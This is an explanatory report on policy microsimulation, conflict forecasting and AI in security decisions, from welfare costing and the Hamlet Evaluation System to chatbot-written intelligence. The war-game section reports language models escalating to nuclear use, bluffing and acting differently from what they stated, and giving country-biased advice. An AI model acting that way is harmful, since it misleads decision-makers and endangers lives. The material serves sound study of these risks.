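A microsimulation starts with a sample of real households from a survey or tax records. Each household has a weight, the number of households in the population it represents. The data are usually a few years old, and the policy would start a year or more from now, so analysts "age" the sample. In static ageing, they change the weights to match population projections and often raise incomes in line with expected inflation. In dynamic ageing, the program uses probabilities to simulate each person's life year by year, so an unmarried woman of 24 might marry at 25 and have a child at 26. Pension models need dynamic ageing because a pension depends on a whole career.

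The program then applies the current rules to every household to get a baseline. It also estimates who will claim, since many people who are entitled to a benefit never apply. Analysts calibrate this step until the number of claimants roughly matches official records. Next, the program applies the new rules. Some models add a labour-supply response, which is a change in how much people work because the new rules alter what an hour of work is worth to them. Finally, the program multiplies each household's result by its weight and adds up the results to produce a total cost and a table of gainers and losers.

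The National Research Council found that most models of the time left out the labour-supply response or handled it very crudely, partly because economists did not agree on its size.

### A job subsidy for four households

Suppose the council of the invented district wants to encourage low earners to work. It will pay them 20% of the first €10,000 they earn in a year. Anyone who earns more than €15,000 loses 20 cents of the subsidy for each euro above that, so the subsidy reaches zero at €25,000.

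The subsidy would start in 2027, but the survey dates from 2024. Household A, which has no earner, represented 800 households in the survey. The analyst expects a factory to close, so she raises household A's weight from 800 to 1,000 and lowers the weight of household D, which includes a factory worker, from 4,200 to 4,000.

| Household | Stands for | Earnings, same hours | Subsidy, same hours | Earnings, new hours | Subsidy, new hours |
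|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | €0 | €0 | €6,000 | €1,200 |
| B | 2,000 | €8,000 | €1,600 | €10,000 | €2,000 |
| C | 3,000 | €20,000 | €1,000 | €19,000 | €1,200 |
| D | 4,000 | €26,000 | €0 | €24,000 | €200 |

If nobody changes their hours, the subsidy costs €6.2 million. If people respond as in the last two columns, it costs €9.6 million, or 55% more. Household A takes a part-time job and household B works longer, as the council hoped. Households C and D work a little less, because the subsidy now replaces part of the income they lose. The first two groups earn €10 million more and the other two earn €11 million less, so the subsidy slightly reduces total earnings.

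The rules of the subsidy are certain, but the new hours are guesses. If every household changes its earnings by only half as much, the cost is €7.5 million. The council might also save money on unemployment benefit. If each household like A gives up €2,000 of it when it finds work, the net cost in the table falls from €9.6 million to €7.6 million. An opponent could argue that those households would have found work anyway, in which case the subsidy did not cause the saving.

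### President Carter's welfare plan

All of these problems arose in 1977, when President Carter proposed the Program for Better Jobs and Income. It would have replaced food stamps and the two main kinds of cash aid with a single payment, created up to 1.4 million public jobs at or near the minimum wage, and enlarged a tax credit that tops up low wages. According to *The Urban Impacts of the Program for Better Jobs and Income* (Danziger, Haveman and colleagues, 1978), a family of four with a member expected to work would have received $2,300. The payment would have stayed the same until the family earned $3,800, then fallen by 50 cents for each further dollar earned, reaching zero at $8,400.

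No existing model could easily handle cash benefits and public jobs together. Three analysts at the health and welfare department, Kasten, Greenberg and Betson, built a new one in five weeks and named it KGB after their initials. It applied the plan's rules to families in a 1976 survey, then estimated who would take a public job and how much other people would change their working hours. The Labor Department paid for its own additions to the older MATH model, so each department had figures to bring to the negotiations over the plan.

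KGB's behavioural numbers came from experiments in Seattle and Denver, in which the government guaranteed some families a minimum income for several years and compared them with similar families without one. The Labor Department summarised the results in the Senate Finance Committee's *Welfare Reform Proposals* (1978). Husbands with a five-year guarantee worked 13% less than those without one, and wives worked about 20% less. Families with a three-year guarantee cut their hours less, presumably because they knew they would soon need their jobs again. A permanent programme might therefore have reduced work more than the experiments could measure.

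Even a small reduction in work can be expensive for the government. In the Labor Department's example, a family that earns $8,000 would get $200 from the plan. If it then earns 5% less, or $7,600, its payment doubles to $400, which leaves the family with the same $8,000 it had before the plan.

The department also described to the senators a cash programme that guaranteed less than many states would offer and withdrew 70 cents for each dollar earned. It told them that only 45% of the extra spending would raise recipients' incomes, while the rest would replace wages they no longer earned. Senator Moynihan noticed that this programme looked much like the president's and asked, "What sense does that make?" The department replied that the president's plan withdrew only about 50 cents per dollar from people expected to work, made them search for a job for eight weeks before getting the higher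 payment, and offered them public jobs. The department expected these features to bring the share of the net new cost that reached recipients as income to over 75%.

That answer depended heavily on the public jobs. In the health and welfare department's simulation, which Danziger and colleagues report, private earnings fall by $1.5 billion, earnings from public jobs rise by $6.3 billion, and total disposable income rises by $4.1 billion. But the 45% figure came from experiments with cash, which provided much less evidence about how people would respond to an offer of a public job.

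The simulation could still show how gains would differ by family income, which no model of national totals could. Families with incomes below $2,000 would gain $310 each on average, while those between $2,000 and $3,000 would gain only $59, because they would lose more of their existing benefits. A legislator could use this difference to find a fault in the plan even if the estimate of its total cost was wrong.

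Senator Curtis asked whether the administration had studied the plan's effect on national output, inflation and private hiring. The Labor Department said it had not used a macroeconometric model because such models "assume fixed parameters" and the plan was meant to change how people behaved. Robert Lucas had made this argument in print two years earlier. It was a good reason to distrust the available models, but without a model, the department had only a verbal argument that private firms would not cut jobs.

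### Why the estimates of its cost differed

The administration estimated the plan's total cost at $31.1 billion and subtracted $28.3 billion for programmes the plan would replace and other savings, which left a net cost of $2.8 billion. A small difference between two large numbers is very sensitive to errors in either. If the total had been 5% higher, the net cost would have been $4.4 billion, an increase of more than 50%.

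The *Review of the Better Jobs and Income Bill* (1978), by Congress's General Accounting Office, questioned about $8 billion of the savings. The largest part was $5.5 billion from job and training programmes, and another $0.7 billion came from extended unemployment benefits. The Labor Department had said that these would expire whether or not the bill passed. The administration had also counted $1.3 billion from a tax in a separate energy bill and $0.4 billion from fighting fraud, which the government might have obtained anyway. Removing all four raises the net cost to $10.7 billion, with no change to the KGB model. The estimate also left out about $3 billion for the larger tax credit, which the administration meant to include in a later tax reform.

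CBO's estimate for fiscal 1982, well over $10 billion, was also several times the administration's. Part of the gap arose because the administration gave its costs in 1978 dollars. The tables the administration submitted to the Senate Finance Committee separate its differences with CBO over savings from those over the cash and jobs parts of the plan. CBO had run the KGB model itself, so the dispute seems to have been less about the model than about its inputs and what to subtract from its results.

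GAO also had doubts about the model. Nobody had fully documented it or had outsiders test it, and the health and welfare department's own check did not show it to be conclusively accurate even for 1978. The cost estimate for cash payments was based on the number of people eligible in 1976, while the estimate for jobs was based on the number needed in 1981. The administration expected unemployment to be 4.75% in 1981 if the bill passed. The bill did not pass, and unemployment that year was about 7.6%. The 1.4 million public jobs amounted to about 1.3% of the labour force, so even if all of them had gone to unemployed people, unemployment would probably have stayed above 6%. The government would then have had to create more jobs or pay cash to more people.

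The bill failed in Congress, so nobody could compare KGB's estimates with the plan's actual effects. By 1980 KGB's three builders had left the department and nobody was using the model. In 1991 the National Research Council reported that the uncertainty of such models in general was "virtually unknown", and that errors at each step might compound. Its overall review, *Improving Information for Social Policy Decisions* (1991), blamed both officials and analysts for investing too little in validation.

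### The stimulus of 2009

Validating a model's estimate can be difficult even when the policy becomes law, as President Obama's stimulus did. In January 2009, shortly before Obama took office, his advisers Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein published *The Job Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Plan*, which estimated how a package of about $775 billion in spending and tax cuts would affect unemployment. They used macroeconometric models to estimate how much each dollar would raise output, and assumed that each additional 1% of output would mean about a million jobs.

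| | Projected without the stimulus | Projected with the stimulus | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | about 9% | about 8% | 10.0% |
| Unemployment at the end of 2010 | 8.8% | 7.0% | 9.5% |

Opponents took the chart as proof that the stimulus had failed, since unemployment was higher with it than Romer and Bernstein had projected without it. But their projection combined a baseline, 8.8% at the end of 2010, with an estimated effect, a reduction of 1.8 percentage points. Either could have been wrong. The total error was 2.5 points, and how much of it belongs to each depends on what unemployment would have been without the stimulus:

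| Unemployment without the stimulus, end of 2010 | True effect of the stimulus | Error in the baseline | Error in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | none | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 10.5% | 1.0 point | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 11.3% | 1.8 points | 2.5 points | none |

Nobody can observe the first column. But unemployment passed 8% in February 2009, the month Obama signed the law, and 9% by May, when the government had spent little of the money. The economy was therefore much weaker than the baseline assumed, which explains a large part of the error. Romer and Bernstein noted in a footnote that some private forecasters expected unemployment of up to 11% without action, but the chart had only one line for that case.

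The size of the effect is harder to settle. CBO's later estimates for the end of 2010 ranged from less than one percentage point to nearly two, so Romer and Bernstein's 1.8 points was close to the top of the range. But CBO's estimates also came largely from economic models, so they are not an independent check. Economists have tried to make an independent check by comparing states that received more money with states that received less. This requires finding differences in funding that did not result from how badly each state was doing.

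Romer and Bernstein could have said that the stimulus would lower unemployment by one to two percentage points from a level nobody could predict well. That estimate would have been less useful in an argument with Congress, but the government could have defended it a year later.

### The Iceberg Index

Governments need to estimate the effects of AI while employers are still learning to use it. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 151 million American workers, built by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and elsewhere. Each simulated worker has an occupation, a set of skills and a location in one of about 3,000 counties. These workers are entries in a database, unlike the language-model agents that other researchers question about policies.

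The data on skills come from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that rates how important skills and activities are in 923 occupations. Chopra and colleagues also collected more than 13,000 AI tools from three online catalogues. They used a language model to identify, from each tool's description, which skills the tool could perform, with 600 occupations as examples and 300 to check the results. People reviewed the model's answers.

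The index is the share of wages paid for skills that AI tools can perform. For example, a payroll clerk might earn $40,000, with half the value of her work coming from entering data, 30% from answering routine questions and 20% from settling disputes. If tools exist for the first two, her exposure is 80%, or $32,000. Adding up such figures across the country, Chopra and colleagues get 11.7% of all wages, or about $1.2 trillion. Counting only computing and technology jobs, where AI use is most visible, gives 2.2%, which they call the Surface Index. Tennessee's Surface Index is 1.3% and its full index is 11.6%, because the state has many office jobs in finance and administration, including in its factories, but few programmers.

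The simulation played little part in these numbers. Chopra and colleagues leave to future work its results on how firms adopt AI and how workers respond. In microsimulation terms, the index has a weighted population and a set of rules but does not yet model behaviour. It is like the first estimate of the job subsidy's cost, before anyone changed their hours, except that the council knew its rules for certain.

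### How well the index has been tested

In one of their two tests, Chopra and colleagues compared the pairs of occupations that have similar skills with the pairs that people often move between, and found an 85% match. The paper describes this figure both as the share of common career moves that are between similar occupations and as the share of similar pairs that people commonly move between, which are different quantities. The data on skills and career moves both come from O\*NET, so the test is less independent than it seems. Most importantly, it tests whether the skills data describe jobs well, which has little to do with whether AI can do those jobs.

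In the other test, Chopra and colleagues sorted states into three groups by the Surface Index and again by how much their residents used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The two rankings put 69% of states in the same group, compared with roughly a third expected by chance. This is reasonable evidence that states with more exposed technology jobs use more AI, but it covers only the 2.2%. There is no such comparison for the office work that makes up most of the 11.7%.

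The mismatches between the index and actual use also give the index little support. The index was higher than actual use would suggest in 18% of states and lower in 13%. Chopra and colleagues take this as a sign that the index detects exposure before firms adopt AI, but the difference amounts to two or three states. They also point out that output, income and unemployment each explain less than 5% of the variation in the full index between states, and conclude that governments need a new measure. That would follow if the index predicted later outcomes for workers. Until someone shows that it does, the low correlations could equally mean that the index measures something unimportant.

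### Why exposure is not a forecast of job losses

Suppose a firm employs ten payroll clerks like the one above, and software can do 80% of their work. The firm might dismiss eight of them, or it might keep all ten and have them settle disputes faster. If the software makes payroll services much cheaper, more customers may buy them and the firm may hire. The firm may also decide that the software makes too many mistakes to use. The index is 80% in every case, because it counts a skill as exposed if a suitable tool exists, regardless of what the tool costs or whether an employer would trust it. The index is also based on the assumption that a tool that works in one occupation will work in others.

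Chopra and colleagues state that the index does not predict job losses or the speed of adoption. They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where damage could occur but not when. The comparison is a little generous, because seismologists base their maps on records of past earthquakes, and nobody yet has a comparable record of AI replacing office workers.

Several states have taken an interest in the index. Two of its authors work for Utah's Office of AI Policy, and another, DeAndrea Salvador, serves in North Carolina's legislature. CNBC reported in November 2025 that Tennessee had cited the index in its plan for AI and the workforce, and that Utah was preparing a report based on it. A citation doesn't show that the index changed how a state spends its money, but the sums at stake are large. Virginia, for example, has committed $1.1 billion to train 32,000 AI graduates.

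To plan for job losses, a labour ministry has to add its own assumptions about AI adoption, which it can do with official scenarios. In an invented slow scenario, firms use AI for a fifth of the exposed work within five years and cut staff for half of that work, which affects 1.2% of wages. In a fast one, they use it for four-fifths and cut staff for three-quarters of that, which affects 7%. Neither scenario has a probability attached, and nor do the British government's five AI futures. The sixfold difference comes entirely from the assumptions about what firms do, so a more precise estimate of exposure would hardly narrow it.

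Payroll records give some idea of what has happened. Chopra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. By August 2026, the same economists put employment for this age group in the most exposed jobs at 19% below that of their peers. This gap is not in itself a sign of mass unemployment, and the title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

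The Iceberg Index could not have predicted this pattern, because it assigns each occupation a single level of exposure regardless of workers' ages. It counts a 23-year-old programmer and a 50-year-old programmer as equally exposed, though an employer may stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses experienced staff. Young workers also earn less, so the wages from their lost jobs would make up only a small share of the total wages at risk.

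The payroll figures also have a baseline problem. They show a gap between young people in exposed jobs and other workers, but some of it could have causes other than AI, such as technology firms that hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. A state could use the index to choose which occupations to watch, and payroll records to see whether employers in those occupations are still hiring beginners. If they have stopped, the state would still need to ask them why before paying for retraining, since a course that prepares people for AI will not help much if the firms have run out of work.

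## Forecasts, war games and AI advice in security decisions

The war in South Vietnam had no front line to follow on a map. American officials called their effort to win the countryside from communist insurgents "pacification". In January 1967, at the request of the Secretary of Defense, they began measuring pacification with the Hamlet Evaluation System. Each month, the American adviser in each district graded all its hamlets, provincial staff reviewed the grades, and a computer in Saigon compiled them. Feichtinger (2022) notes in *Computing Counterinsurgency* that the system was highly controversial even at the time.

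### Grading the hamlets

The main part of the form had 18 indicators, each graded from A to E. Half concerned security, such as insurgent attacks and the hamlet's plan for its own defence, and half concerned development, such as schools and medical care. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, the hamlet's score is the average of the 18 grades. A hamlet with a B on every security indicator and a D on every development indicator scores 3, the same as a hamlet with those grades reversed, even though the first is much more secure.

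The army hired the Simulmatics Corporation to test the system. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) explain in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* that nobody had an independent standard of pacification for validating the grades, so they tested whether other observers agreed with the advisers. Students from Saigon University interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The study's analysts turned the answers into grades on the same scale, then added a set of their own based on all the interviews. The table gives each set's correlation with the advisers' grades, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

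| Source of the other grades | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | too little information | too little information |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues called the system "basically sound" for the whole country and for districts, but not yet reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet. The evidence that it was sound at the broader levels is thin. The adviser's grade was within one letter of the villagers' in 69% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67%. The villagers, rather than the advisers, may have been wrong, or they may have been afraid to talk to strangers. But the hamlets with the lowest grades were also too dangerous for the interviewers to enter, so the test left out the places the army most needed to know about.

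### Pressure to show progress

Advisers were grading the progress of a programme they had come to Vietnam to advance. Three-quarters of those in the study drew on information from the South Vietnamese district chief, whose work the grades also reflected on. Some advisers also had far too much to do. Nine out of ten advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets broadly agreed with the study's analysts, compared with two out of five with 80 or more, though these samples are tiny.

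Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers inflated their grades over the course of a tour, and only one adviser said he considered how his superior would receive them. This is weak evidence, since few officers would admit to this even anonymously. The advisers were also more optimistic than the other observers, especially about development. Pool and colleagues warned that if commanders paid more attention to the grades, advisers might take this as a call to show progress, and they wanted the army to keep the grades out of officers' performance reviews. Connable (2012), in *Embracing the Fog of War*, a RAND study of how armies assess their own campaigns, is much more critical of the system and describes pressure on advisers to report improvement. By 1970 American officials believed 93% of the rural population lived in relatively secure villages.

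### From a grade to a bombing target

In a later version of the system, a computer assigned the final grade instead of the adviser. According to an article reposted in Naked Capitalism's *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* (2016), the computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score between 1 and 5, rounded it to a whole number and did not save the original. Air Force planners, who used the scores to choose targets, saw only the rounded number. A hamlet at 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one at 2.51 as a 3, and hamlets just below a threshold were substantially more likely to be bombed than those just above it.

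This accident created something close to an experiment. Hamlets on either side of a threshold were practically identical beforehand, so any later difference probably came from the bombs. Two economists, Dell and Querubin, found in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced non-communist civic life. On this evidence, the planners would have been wrong to bomb even if every score had been accurate. The scores indicated where the government was weak, but the planners had no comparable evidence about what an air strike would do there.

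Researchers still find the records useful. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used them to study killings of civilians and found that the killings depended on how much territory each side controlled, as existing theories of civil war predict. This pattern would be unlikely if the grades were pure invention, although advisers who heard of a killing may also have lowered the hamlet's security grade, which would create part of the pattern. Historians can tolerate a good deal of error in individual grades because it tends to cancel out over thousands of hamlets, but that did not protect the people living in a wrongly graded hamlet.

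### Forecasting civil wars

In 1994 the US government set up the State Failure Task Force, a group of academics funded by the Central Intelligence Agency and later renamed the Political Instability Task Force. Its best-known model, published in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010), forecasts the start of a civil war or the breakdown of a democracy two years ahead. It uses only four inputs: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and official discrimination against minorities. Regime type matters most, and partial democracies split into hostile factions are at the greatest risk. Goldstone and colleagues report that, using data from 1955 to 2003, the model separated countries that became unstable from those that did not with over 80% accuracy.

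The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2007, used much more data. Software read millions of news stories and recorded who had done what to whom, and the modellers combined these records with facts about each country. They had to forecast five kinds of events, including rebellion and international crisis, in 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific. *Crisis Early Warning and Decision Support*, by the programme's manager (O'Brien, 2010), describes the targets: 80% of forecasts right, 80% of actual crises predicted, and 70% of warnings followed by a crisis. Of three competing teams, only the one led by Lockheed Martin did well enough to continue. Military commands, including Pacific Command, later tried the system.

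Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run ViEWS and publish its forecasts every month, so anyone can check them. It first forecast, up to three years ahead, the probability of political violence in African countries and in squares of land about 55 kilometres across. It now also estimates numbers of deaths and covers countries worldwide. The inputs include past violence, political institutions, economic conditions and geography. Britain's foreign ministry and a United Nations commission for western Asia have worked with the project.

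A common measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the chance that a randomly chosen month with conflict had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen month without. Hegre and colleagues (2019) introduced the project in *ViEWS* and report values above 0.9 for conflicts between governments and rebels, where guessing would give 0.5. But a country at war one month is usually still at war the next, so a model can score well by predicting that wars continue. The ICEWS figures have the same weakness, because a long-running insurgency counts as a new success every quarter. Diplomats already know about current wars, so forecasts of new ones would be more useful to them, but new wars are rare.

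### Three true warnings and 33 false ones

Suppose 170 countries are at peace, and a civil war begins in an average of 2% of them, or 3.4 countries, each year. A model correctly classifies 80% of the countries where a war will start and 80% of those where one will not.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War starts | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| No war starts | 33.3 | 133.3 | 166.6 |
| Total | 36.0 | 134.0 | 170.0 |

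About three warnings are true and about 33 are false, so a country with a warning still has a 92% chance of staying at peace. A program that never issued a warning would classify 98% of countries correctly but be useless. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a warning system for rare events.

The way researchers choose their sample can hide this. To learn what distinguishes unstable countries, they often compare each outbreak with a few peaceful cases. With 100 outbreaks and 300 peaceful cases, the same model gives 80 true warnings and 60 false ones, so 57% of its warnings are right instead of 7.5%. King and Zeng (2001) found in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* that errors of this kind had made the task force's early probabilities too high and its claims about accuracy exaggerated. They showed how to correct the results, and they thought the task force had collected the best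 existing data on state failure.

Such warnings can still be useful. In the example, a country with a warning is about 15 times as likely to go to war as a country without one. Suppose a war does €1 billion of damage, and a mediation mission costs €2 million and prevents one war in ten. On average, the mission prevents €7.5 million of damage in a country with a warning and about €0.5 million in a country without one, so the government should spend its money on the 36 countries with warnings. A military deployment that costs €100 million and prevents half of all wars would prevent only about €38 million of damage on average, even in a country with a warning. Mueller and Rauh (2022) make a fuller version of this argument in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* and conclude that prevention could pay for itself even with imperfect forecasts.

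A warning like this justifies sending a diplomat or reading the local newspapers more carefully, but not sending troops. A ministry that acts on such warnings would also have to accept looking foolish most of the time. If it sends 36 mediators and 33 of them find nothing, somebody in parliament will ask why they were sent, and if the other three succeed, the ministry will have difficulty proving that they prevented a war.

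### Language models in war games

In a war game, players take the parts of governments or commanders in an imagined conflict, and their choices determine what happens next. Armies have used war games for two centuries to practise decisions and find gaps in plans. The games are slow and need experts who are hard to bring together, so language models are attractive as substitute players.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first widely discussed results on language models in war games. In each game, one language model played all eight countries in a fictional world. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began with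 no crisis. All five models tested, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, tended to escalate, often through arms races and sometimes suddenly. A few games ended in nuclear strikes. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, was the most violent.

That experiment had no human players for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did. It compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with similar teams simulated by language models, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on the broad course of action but differed considerably on particular moves, and some models were more aggressive. When the models simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated experts got along with what the paper calls "farcical harmony".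 Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results.

In 2025 Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, at the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested seven newer models on 400 expert-written scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. The models had to recommend what a named country should do. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The advice also depended on the country, and the models often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

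For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 full war games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, said what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had said. The models bluffed and planned around each other's bluffs. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

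Military organisations are building tools of this kind. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a prototype that uses language models and simulations to help staff draft and test war plans, first for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The prototype did not yet exist when the contract was announced, so the quality of the resulting plans could not be judged. The commands could test this with a blind comparison of plans written with and without the tool.

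### Would a president do the same?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite crises as dangerous as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Human players in war games are also more cautious than Payne's models. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly's study of the records of American war games from the Cold War, found that officials were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when nothing real was at stake.

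One explanation for the difference is the models' training data. Rivera and colleagues suggest that writing on international relations is mostly about how countries escalate. The design of the game also matters. A player who is given a list of actions that includes nuclear strikes, and who must be ahead of a rival by turn 15, has reasons to keep escalating that a real president, whose family would be in danger, does not. If adding a deadline can make a restrained player aggressive, then a figure like 95% reflects the game's design at least as much as the players' tendencies.

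Payne thinks simulations could become a powerful tool for studying strategy if researchers calibrate them against how people actually reason. That will be difficult because a language model's training data already includes accounts of how well-known crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, ended. To test whether a simulated leader makes the same decisions as the real one, researchers would have to use crises that happened after the model was trained, or records that were still secret then, and there are few of either.

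A planner can still use such a game to find a move nobody on the staff had considered, because even an unlikely move can be worth preparing for. The experiments are most informative about the language models themselves. A headquarters that takes advice from a model ought to know whether it recommends harsher measures for one country than for another, or changes its recommendations when someone mentions a deadline, whether or not any human leader behaves the same way.

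### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report written with the help of a chatbot. CNN reported this on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, so there is no official version. The table traces the case from the analyst to the planned boarding.

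| Step | What the sources described | How firmly it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Intelligence on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo, came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii | Unnamed sources |
| Question | A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it | Unnamed sources; CNN could not establish which chatbot |
| Error | The chatbot identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme | Unnamed sources; CNN could not establish what the cargo was |
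| Report | The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format, and sent out the report | Unnamed sources |
| Response | The military moved to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Boarding | Armed personnel prepared to board, with aircraft already in the air | Two unnamed sources |
| Halt | Officials looked more closely at the report, found the error and stopped the operation | Unnamed sources |

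The difference between four sources and two comes from Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Accounts of the crucial second step also differ. The Indian Express writes that the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of classified signals intelligence and public information. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined them. The analyst would have known what the chatbot had to work with if he or she chose the material, but may never have seen the evidence if the chatbot found it in government databases.

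The story's claims grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. Business Today writes that senior commanders "authorised" the interception, which goes further than preparing for one. Nearly every version includes the remarks that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* attributes both to one source, while The Indian Express attributes them to two. The claim that the report almost started a war is an opinion. Boarding the ship would very likely have caused a serious quarrel with China, but China might well have responded only with a furious protest.

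The core of the account is still fairly credible, since four people described the move to intercept and the Pentagon had the chance to deny it. The weakest part is the explanation of the error. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that it is not known what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had misread the intelligence. Nobody has said publicly that the analyst had evidence against the chatbot's answer, so it is unclear whether this was automation bias.

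The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the finished report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate, whereas an answer in a chat window looks like something to check. Air Force planners in Vietnam had a similar problem when they received a figure of 2 and could not see that it had been rounded from 2.49.

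Such mistakes are more likely when the event is rare. Suppose analysts run the manifests of 10,000 ships through a chatbot, one ship is carrying nuclear components, and the chatbot correctly classifies 99% of ships with such components and 99% of ships without them. It will probably flag the ship carrying them, along with about 100 others. The Maritime Executive describes the vessel in the real case as already suspect, which would make a flag more likely to be correct, although the published accounts do not explain why anyone suspected it.

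More analysts will soon be in the same position. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification. The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used its platform, GenAI.mil. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and one said that AI lets people reach bad ideas faster. The sources also said that there was no common standard for checking AI-generated information and that the new tools had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly.

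American intelligence was also wrong about a Chinese ship in 1993, when no chatbot was involved. The United States insisted that the container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. That dispute lasted for weeks, which gave the governments time to agree on an inspection. In 2026, if two of CNN's sources are right, aircraft had taken off before anyone rechecked the report.

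## Whether simulated citizens predict how people respond

Language models that play presidents in war games can also play commuters, patients or taxpayers. Before adopting a toll or a benefit cut, a ministry could ask these simulated citizens how they would react. Their answers are easy to get but much harder to check against what real people later do.

### How a simulated public works

Suppose the council of the invented district wants to know how many people would still drive into the town centre if it charged them €3. An analyst starts with personas, descriptions of the people she wants to simulate. The simplest give only age, sex, job and income. She could add a real person's survey answers or interview transcript. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, uses an international survey of adult skills to simulate how Canadians with different abilities would judge their country's AI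 strategy.

The analyst puts each persona into a prompt with the date, the toll and a question, such as how likely this person is to drive into town tomorrow. If the simulation covers several weeks, the prompt also needs memories. Each character in *Generative Agents* (2023) had a stored record of its experiences, called a memory stream. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) uses a simpler method for a simulated mayor who sets business restrictions every week. The program draws five past weeks at random, favouring recent ones. After 20 weeks, a single draw is nearly seven times as likely to pick the latest week as the first. Agents can also interact if the program copies one agent's message into another's prompt.

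The analyst then combines the answers. If a nurse has a 0.9 probability of driving, a student 0.2 and a pensioner 0.4, the average is 0.5. To turn this into a number of cars, she needs past data. If an average of 0.8 went with 24,000 cars a day and an average of 0.6 with 20,000, she can draw a line through the two points:

cars = 8,000 + 20,000 × average probability

For the toll, the line gives 18,000 cars. This calibration corrects a language model that always overestimates how much people drive, but only if the model overestimates by the same amount under a toll that nobody has paid before.

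In older agent-based models, the analyst wrote the rule by which simulated people make decisions. A driver might stay at home whenever the toll and fuel cost more than the trip is worth to him. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) describes this as the bottleneck of such models, because the modeller has to anticipate everything that might affect a decision. In newer simulations, a language model replaces the rule, and often nothing else. In the evacuation simulator presented in *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses each person's intended destination, while ordinary code moves the crowd and spreads the fire.

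### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave a language model each interview transcript and told it to answer as that person.

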